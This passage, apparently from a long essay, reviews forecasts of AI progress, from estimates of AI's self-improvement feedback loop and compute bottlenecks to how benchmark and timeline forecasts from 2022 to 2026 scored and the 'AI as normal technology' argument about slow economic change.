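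Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho had estimated the same quantity for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Their estimate was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for some other programs. The data were too uncertain to show whether the value for AI research is above or below 1, and progress in chess programs may be a poor guide to it.

Ramez Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If 1 is the strength it needs, its present strength is 0.1 to 0.2 by this calculation, well below even the estimate for Stockfish. Naam argues that large amounts of AI work produce sharply diminishing returns and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources.

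Part of Naam's case now looks weaker. Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, but six weeks later METR reported that Anthropic's pace had doubled. A one-off doubling is still compatible with a weak loop, since it could come from AI taking over work that people used to do. Naam's argument would fail if progress kept accelerating after AI had taken over most of that work. Naam also accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and asks for better data.

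### Whether chips for experiments limit the loop

The equation for *S* has no term for computing power, although AI researchers need it to test their ideas. Eth and Davidson treat fixed computing power as one of two major obstacles to an explosion. The other is the time needed to train each new model, which sets a minimum length for each round. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a minimum of this kind keeps growth finite.

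Leaving out chips also makes estimates of *r* too high. Companies gave their growing research staff more and more computing power, so counting only researchers attributes to them progress that the chips helped produce. If labour and compute had grown equally fast, Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute would reduce a combined *r* of 1.2 to 0.66 when only labour grows. The combined *r* would have to exceed 1.8 for the loop to accelerate with a fixed supply of chips. Compute grew faster than staff, so the correction should be larger.

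Greenblatt's formula assumes that more labour can always make up for missing compute, though each further unit of compute takes more labour to replace. That may be too optimistic. If every idea needs an experiment of a certain size, a million AI researchers with no more chips than before will soon be waiting to run their experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

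Two versions of the model gave opposite results. In the basic version, labour and compute were substitutes, so a company could largely replace one with the other. The second version accounted for the fact that experiments on the best models need more compute as those models grow. In that version, labour and compute were complements, so extra researchers were of little use without extra chips. The second version seems more realistic if the leading companies must test ideas at nearly full scale, but the first is the better guide if small experiments predict the results of large ones. The data cover only four companies over ten years, which is too little to choose between the two versions.

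Better judgement could loosen the limit. If AI's judgement let a company learn as much from half as many experiments, the effect would be the same as doubling its compute for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, algorithms would then improve about 1.37 times as fast, since 2^0.45 ≈ 1.37. To sustain an explosion, AI would have to repeat this gain many times, but even a researcher with perfect judgement would have to run some experiments.

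### From AI research to everything else

An SAR has to be superhuman only at AI research. The TED-AI forecast also depends on the SAR quickly producing AI that outperforms experts in medicine, law, management and every other cognitive field. For TED-AI to have a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, the SAR must be very likely to arrive in 2027, and TED-AI must usually follow within months.

Tadepalli objects that METR's study provides no evidence about this step. In the AI Futures Model, TED-AI is a later milestone on the same path as the SAR, so anything that brings the SAR closer also brings TED-AI closer. People who expect a long wait usually reject this assumption because they think progress outside AI research will depend on things that faster research cannot supply, such as data from other fields. Learning that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks gives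 them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but does not claim to have settled the matter.

In a debate with Ege Erdil hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Kokotajlo replies that faster research would remove the limitations themselves. Today's AI needs far more data than a person to learn a skill. Kokotajlo expects this weakness to "melt away relatively quickly" after AI research is automated, leaving AI that can learn flexibly from all sorts of experience (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). If AI learned as efficiently as people do, a shortage of data in other fields would matter much less. Human researchers have been looking for a way to achieve this for years, and it is unclear whether automated researchers would find one within months.

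Patel had come to a similar view that month. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In the essay of 13 November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

AI's progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2023 AI failed at four-digit addition, and in the autumn of 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that AI still showed very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved the prize problem without these abilities. He also argues that they matter less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas AI companies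 mainly want to know whether a method works.

Patel gives the transformer as an example. Many researchers had recognised the value of attention, its central mechanism, before the transformer was published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the design two years earlier. AI that combined known ideas and tested the results might find many such improvements. The example fits Patel's argument well, but it is easy in hindsight to see which of the many ideas available in 2015 were worth combining.

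Critics doubted that companies can score AI research as easily as they can score a proof. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that an AI cannot exploit. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) proposes several measures, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel adds that good learning methods tend to work on many kinds of tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating text and images.

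Patel also paid for a study of the data problem by Jerry Han, a Princeton student. Han compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the better data came from improved filtering and artificially generated text. AI researchers can do that work without expertise in any other field, so an SAR presumably could too. The study is useful evidence about pretraining, but it doesn't cover skills that people rarely write down, or work such as running a business, where it can take years to find out whether a decision was right.

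Patel accepts that present AI is worse than people at almost everything, including editing his videos, even though it can solve a Millennium Prize problem. His forecast assumes that automated research will produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Those models came out about six years apart, so the pace would have to be six times the historical one, or three times Anthropic's current pace. At Anthropic's current pace, the same progress would take three years from the arrival of automated researchers, and 2030 would be much harder to meet.

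### How likely the explosion is

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how strong the feedback loop is. Erdil sees a 10 to 20% chance that, over the next three years, AI progress will feed on itself through many orders of magnitude by making better use of a fixed stock of chips and data. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. In Patel's summary of the debate, Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median forecast for full automation is 2040.

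Together, these two numbers imply that the forecast combines two very different outcomes, one quick and one slow. If such an explosion would lead to full automation well before 2040, the 20% accounts for two fifths of the probability that Erdil assigns to the years before the median, and the chance of full automation by 2040 without an explosion by 2029 is only about 38%. The 2040 median alone doesn't show this split, and better evidence about *r* could move the median by many years in either direction.

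The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position between the two in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility. He also doubts that METR's report should have changed so many minds, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described much of their internal acceleration.

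Erdil still expects substantial progress in AI by the end of 2027, including systems that can beat any game on the Steam video game store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

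## How recent forecasts have scored

Many forecasts from 2021 to early 2026 can now be scored, though the forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 cannot yet. Most give a number or a probability for a named test, which makes them easier to score than the predictions of Simon and Minsky. Forecasters have usually underestimated how well AI would do on these tests, while people who made bold public predictions about its wider abilities have usually expected too much.

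### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. Rose Hadshar later used their answers in Cotra's model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 short-term questions that now have answers. Four of these questions concern AI's results on specific tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

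| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems with free answers) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to professional level) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results were better than the forecasters expected. A low probability isn't a mistake in itself, because things with a 10% chance should happen a tenth of the time, but these misses were all in the same direction. Earlier forecasters had made the same error on two of these tests, MATH and MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in*, a 2023 post, reports that the first round of forecasts for both did badly, with the true scores far out in the upper tail of the forecast distributions.

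The participants overestimated progress in some technologies, so the results don't fit a general rule that forecasters underestimate new technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. Both groups also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

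Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants couldn't beat two very simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat trend extrapolation. The institute explains that the questions favoured the algorithms, since many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, the result is some evidence for extending trends in AI instead of adjusting them by feel, though forecasters still have to decide which years to fit the trend to.

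### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did better over a single year. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI later compared their median answers with the best results at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
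| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in Python software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks remarkably accurate, but OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best score from 2% to 24%. People who answered in January therefore had much less of the increase left to predict. Even so, 40% was not an obvious answer. The 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) gave a median of about 66%, and even their lower quartile of 52% was too high.

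Cybench was the worst miss, at 20 percentage points. Epoch read a few dozen respondents' explanations and found two likely causes. Some respondents had judged the test to be hard without extrapolating from its past scores. Others thought companies would not publish high scores on a hacking test because doing so would attract scrutiny. Epoch called the OSWorld forecast "fairly close" when the best known result was 66.3%, but it later corrected that result to 72.6%, which made the miss larger.

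Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified. They argued that reasoning models suit coding tasks, that companies work hard to raise their scores on this test, and that scores usually climb quickly once they leave the bottom of the S-curve. Epoch thinks these arguments were right and is slightly puzzled that scores did not get closer to 90%.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Many respondents had argued that AI would struggle to invent a new kind of threat, but the weapons rating could also rise if AI gave real help to people with only basic training. The forecasts for revenue and public concern were less accurate than those for benchmarks.

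### The expert panel and Todd's scorecard

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey, since June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more.

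AI reached 94% in September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's review of his own and other people's forecasts (Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd, a writer on AI who had joined the panel in August 2025, was more optimistic about AI than most panellists. He had forecast 32% by the end of 2026, but the best score passed that a year early.

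The old forecasts and the new scores refer to slightly different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If some of those errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, part of the rise to 94% came from fixing the test. The 32% forecast was already wrong on the old version, so the update doesn't explain its error.

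Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the speed of progress. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the faster trend and the older one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

The S-curve behind Epoch's index makes the second reason more exact, because on that curve ability rises linearly with the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Between the opening of the 2025 survey and the end of that year, FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 40.7%, which adds 3.5 to this logarithm. The rise from 40.7% to 94% adds only 3.1. A forecaster who extended the pace of the first 13 months would have predicted about 89% for the end of September 2026, close to the actual result. But starting from o3's 24% in December 2024 gives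 a much slower pace and a prediction of 55%. Moving the starting date by three weeks thus changes the prediction by about 34 percentage points, so using the right scale helps less than it seems.

Coding forecasts failed even faster. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd, who had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025. These percentages are coarse because, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. Four earlier models had already solved three between them.

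The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon show most clearly how fast the experts assumed progress would be. When a survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which is METR's long-run rate since 2019. At METR's rate for models since 2023, one doubling every 131 days, the horizon would have reached 5.8 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd had forecast about six hours for the end of the year, and in October that seemed on track.

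In the same survey, the median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. Eight hours is only 1.2 doublings beyond 3.4 hours, so the two medians are consistent only if the doubling time lengthens from seven months to well over two years after 2026. The superforecasters' median of 2028 requires a milder slowdown. Perhaps some experts expected progress to stall. Or people may extend a trend when asked about this year, but pick a year that sounds reasonable when asked about a more distant milestone.

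### Cotra's forecast for 2026

People who follow the subject professionally made such misses too. Ajeya Cotra, who had come third among the forecasters for 2025, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. The longest 50% horizon was then about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case the recent, faster trend was real. Her 20th to 80th percentile range was 15 to 40 hours.

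In February, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain and only half of Cotra's median, but one more doubling would reach that median, and ten months of the year remained. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, in which Cotra withdraws the forecast, gives more direct evidence. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

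Cotra's revised forecast was more than 100 hours by the end of 2026. Getting there from 12 hours in ten months takes about three doublings, or one about every 100 days. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours on METR's newer set of tasks in September, and one more doubling at the latest rate would bring that to about 80 hours by the end of December. The January forecast was clearly too low, and the revised one may be slightly too high.

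Cotra also had a reason to doubt that the horizon would keep its meaning. A team can usefully split up a month-long project but not the fixing of one small bug, and a project that takes years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If AI can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some AI systems might manage much larger projects by assigning pieces to others. A colleague of Cotra's at METR proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. On that view, a horizon measured in one person's working hours could start to grow superexponentially even if AI's underlying ability didn't. Cotra expected dividing work this way to succeed only partly, because people on a large project also rely on a shared sense of the whole.

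### The mathematics results of 2026

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, AI solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

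On 6 October, OpenAI announced solutions to hundreds of open problems. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first responses. Tim Santens had considered one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found a favourite technique of his in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, working with the company's internal Claude models. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft by Brune and van Erven (2026), also lists the Erdős unit distance conjecture among the year's results and says that finding proofs is no longer the main bottleneck in mathematics.

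Better-informed forecasters did better than the researchers in the survey, but their forecasts were still too low. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it below 30%. Todd's estimate was 7% by December 2027. Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that require new insight. So the researchers may have misjudged how capable AI had to be to solve a famous open problem, as well as how fast it would improve. They could have forecast benchmark scores perfectly and still have thought that such a problem was far beyond AI with those scores.

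A question's rules can also make forecasters seem to expect slower progress than they do. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognises the solution, at least two years after publication. A solution from autumn 2026 therefore can't count before late 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he gave only 2% for 2027 mainly because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median of 17 forecasters was still December 2035 in June 2026, but that question requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

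Mayland's forecast relied heavily on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. The timing was about right, though OpenAI was the first to solve one. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve such a problem during 2025, but none did.

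### Anthropic's "powerful AI" by early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The company meant AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work on its own for days or weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In the autumn of 2025 Ryan Greenblatt worked out what would have to happen for the date to be right, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

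Anthropic wrote "we expect" in its announcement, but in the document it submitted, it wrote only that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as" the dates it gave. Greenblatt assumed Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. Greenblatt's proposed test for powerful AI is whether it can do virtually all AI research and development without people, as well as most scientific research and office work that people can do remotely. Under this test, the prediction fails if AI clearly can't do these things by the start of July 2027.

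Anthropic had published almost no intermediate steps, so Greenblatt reconstructed some by taking the sequence of events in *AI 2027*, shortening it to about 60% of its original length, and working backwards from March 2027.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | Most tasks that take an engineer a day |
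| June 2026 | almost 3x | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5x | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | far higher | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | far higher | Virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | far higher | "Powerful AI" |

The claim about speed is in the third column. Greenblatt put AI's horizon on real engineering tasks at about 1.5 hours in October 2025. To reach two working weeks (80 hours) by June 2026, that horizon had to double almost six times in eight months, or once every six weeks. METR's fastest published doubling time is about twice as long.

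Greenblatt considered several ways progress might still outpace the trend. AI could speed up its own development, but even if engineers worked ten times as fast, overall progress might be only about 70% faster. The horizon could grow superexponentially, but almost all of the effect would have to arrive within the next two doublings. A breakthrough could break the trend, but Greenblatt thought breakthroughs that large happen about once a decade. Greenblatt had most sympathy for the objection that AI had barely been able to do software engineering on its own 18 months earlier, so no trend had much history behind it. Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at 6%.

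By early December 2026, progress was well behind the reconstructed steps. Greenblatt's rule of thumb is that AI's horizon on a company's own engineering tasks is about half its METR horizon. By that rule, a METR horizon of one work week corresponds to about two and a half days of real engineering, which is past the March step and a quarter of the way to the June step. OpenAI's data suggest that progress was even further behind. In October, its agents still failed at three quarters of the tasks that involved code for serving models, but in the June step AI usually succeeds at a large project of this kind. The speed-up of engineers is harder to judge because estimates for the leading companies range from under 2x to 12x, the figure from Anthropic's staff polls.

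The prediction is for early 2027, and AI has arguably already met its standard in mathematics. But METR found that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training at Anthropic, so it would have to improve a lot in the remaining months for the prediction to come true. Even the AI Futures Project gives TED-AI at most a 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Greenblatt's own forecast was too slow. Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look roughly like the step for March, and took METR's trend to imply time horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% by the end of the year. METR measured more than three hours at 80% in May. Actual progress has been between the two forecasts.

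In March 2025, Amodei made a narrower prediction, that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within twelve. After the first deadline passed in September 2025, Greenblatt concluded that the 90% prediction had not come true, though AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed. The second deadline passed in March 2026, and seven months later AI wrote most of the code at Google DeepMind, but most code changes still needed a person. So the prediction was roughly right about the direction but wrong about the dates. It was also a poor guide to productivity, since Anthropic's employees reported in autumn 2025 that AI made them only 20 to 40% faster, even though it was probably writing most of their code.

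Todd's rule is that what company leaders say will happen in six months takes six to 18. Some other public predictions have missed by more than that. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series, reviews predictions about 2025 and finds that most overestimated AI. Elon Musk expected that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Another forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but the best result was about half that. The review notes a selection effect, since people who expect little from the next year seldom announce it. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that *AI 2027* also overestimated the speed of progress, though by less.

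### From a score to a date

The people who best forecast recent progress may still be wrong about when transformative AI will arrive. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls it naive to reason that, because the 2025 forecasters were about right on benchmarks, their median date of 2030 for AI that beats people at every task is perhaps about right too.

A long list of misses can contain very little independent evidence. The four AI questions from the 2022 tournament are an example. If each group is treated as a single forecaster and the questions as independent, multiplying the probabilities gives all four results a 1 in 32,000 chance under the superforecasters' forecasts and a 1 in 500 chance under the experts'. The results would then favour the experts' view by 65 to 1. But language models improved faster than expected, which probably explains all four results.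 If the results could only occur together, the chance of all four could be as high as each group's lowest single probability, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The evidence would then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1.

Todd's scorecard has the same structure. The outcomes for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon all depended on whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue. Forecasters who expected it to continue look accurate on every question, but they could be wrong on all of them at once if growth in computing power slows.

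The scored questions also cover areas of AI where progress is easiest to produce and measure. Programs can grade benchmarks, and often proofs, so companies can train models on thousands of similar problems. The forecast for RE-Bench was almost perfect, but Epoch notes that the benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research in a codebase of millions of lines. A forecaster can be right about RE-Bench without knowing when AI will take over such research.

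People who expect human-level AI at very different times often agree about benchmarks. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected it by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The later group did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch names Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil as two forecasters who differ mainly over how well benchmarks show how far AI still has to go, a disagreement that next year's scores can't settle. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

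Another approach is to start from the experts' dates and adjust them for past underestimates of the speed of progress. For example, the LEAP experts' median date for AGI is 2050, if it arrives this century. A forecaster could shorten that wait by the same factor by which an earlier forecast turned out to be too long.

| Earlier miss | Expected wait divided by actual wait | "Corrected" date for AGI |
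|---|---|---|
| Horizon doubling every 7 months instead of every 131 days | 1.6 | 2041 |
| LEAP's FrontierMath forecast for 2030 | about 5 | 2031 |
| Researchers' date for a major open problem | about 17 | 2027 |

All three corrections are based on real forecasting errors, but they give dates 14 years apart. Past underestimates of progress are a reason to move a late forecast earlier, but they don't establish how far. Nor are they evidence for 2027 in particular, which needs a separate argument about what remains to be done.

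The scores support wider ranges. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, found that people who forecast AI were overconfident in both directions. Among the forecasts above, the superforecasters' 2.3% for an Olympiad gold medal was too low, and McLau's 60% for a Millennium problem in 2025 was too high. Pooling forecasts helped in the 2022 tournament, but the pooled forecast on AI was still too low, because a median can't remove an error that most of the group shares.

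AI systems may soon make many of these forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how quickly that skill declines as questions become less traditional. The next group of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030, which will better test human forecasters' longer-range judgement. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

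## The case that fast AI progress will bring slower change

Most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but Todd notes that they were right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment by now. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer an explanation for why AI could improve so quickly without yet having those effects. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. The essay predicted that AI would transform the economy and society over decades.

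Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity and the internet, which changed the world only as people and organisations learned to use them. They present a transition lasting decades as their median outcome, but give no probabilities. Their follow-up that September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), explains that they expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. We therefore can't judge their view by whether a new model is a disappointment or a breakthrough. When members of the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be much like 2025.

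### From a method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to economic change into four stages. In slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an example and a measure for each stage, along with what limits its speed.

| Stage | Example | Measure | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
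| Products | AI code editors | Uplift studies | AI can do a task, but not reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and some uses are risky |
| Reorganised work | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

Time horizons, the ECI and uplift belong to the first two rows. A capability can stall at any later stage. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts blog post reviewing the essay, quotes the essay's example of a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

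Good products can also go unused. Almost a year after reasoning models first appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. At the last stage, one organisation often can't change unless others do too. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

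The later stages can also slow the first. The chess program AlphaZero surpassed every human player after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took decades because developers had to put them on real roads to find out what went wrong. If most work is more like driving than chess, slow adoption will make AI improve more slowly. The mathematics results of 2026 show that some valuable work is more like chess.

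### Why the slowest stage sets the pace

If each stage starts when the one before it ends, the wait for economic change is the sum of the four:

$$T = T_{\text{methods}} + T_{\text{products}} + T_{\text{adoption}} + T_{\text{reorganisation}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capability is four years away. Companies then need two years to build reliable products with it, most employers take six years to adopt them, and reorganising work around them takes another twelve.

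| Assumption | Methods | Products | Adoption | Reorganised work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 years |
| Capability arrives in half the time | 2 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 22 years |
| Capability arrives today | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 years |
| Reorganisation takes half the time | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 18 years |
| AI makes all later stages ten times as fast | 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 6 years |

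Halving the time to the capability shortens the total time to economic change by only 8%. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder about two years earlier. In the starting case, a two-year shift would bring economic change in 22 years instead of 24.

The result is very different in the last row, where AI makes the later stages ten times as fast. Developing the capability then takes four of the six remaining years, so halving that time shortens the total by a third. Two forecasters can therefore agree about when a capability will arrive and still disagree by almost two decades about when it will affect the economy.

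In reality the stages overlap, since employers adopt today's AI while companies develop the next version. This overlap shortens the total wait, but the change still isn't complete until its slowest part is finished.

### The position in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, the same day that the AI Futures Project forecast superhuman AI researchers in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They also announced a nonprofit research organisation called STABL.

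They contrast this with two other positions. Some people, including many heads of AI companies, expect superintelligence to overcome any obstacle. Others treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the difference with medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster but clinical trials would still take years. People who want to preserve existing rules often end the discussion there. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing and how regulators might change their procedures.

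The length of the later stages therefore depends partly on political choices. This also makes the forecast harder to test, because if a government sped up change by reforming its drug trials, Narayanan and Kapoor could still have been right about what caused the delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis has shifted most on AI that automates AI research. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it, and they barely discussed it because they believed better technical design could not remove obstacles outside the technology. They acknowledged in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved self-improvement. Fourteen months later, they take the possibility seriously enough to include measuring it in STABL's research agenda. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, probably with AI as the main cause, makes "nowhere close" look too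 confident, though a doubling is far from full automation.

One of the original essay's predictions about capability is also in doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. According to Scott Alexander, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on such questions. The prediction would be wrong only if AI clearly beats them. Even then, the economic argument could still hold, because it depends on how quickly organisations change rather than on a limit to AI's abilities.

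### Revenue, work and the wider economy

Forecasters underestimated AI's early adoption as well as its capabilities. The table gives figures from Todd. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
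| Largest AI company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | About 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

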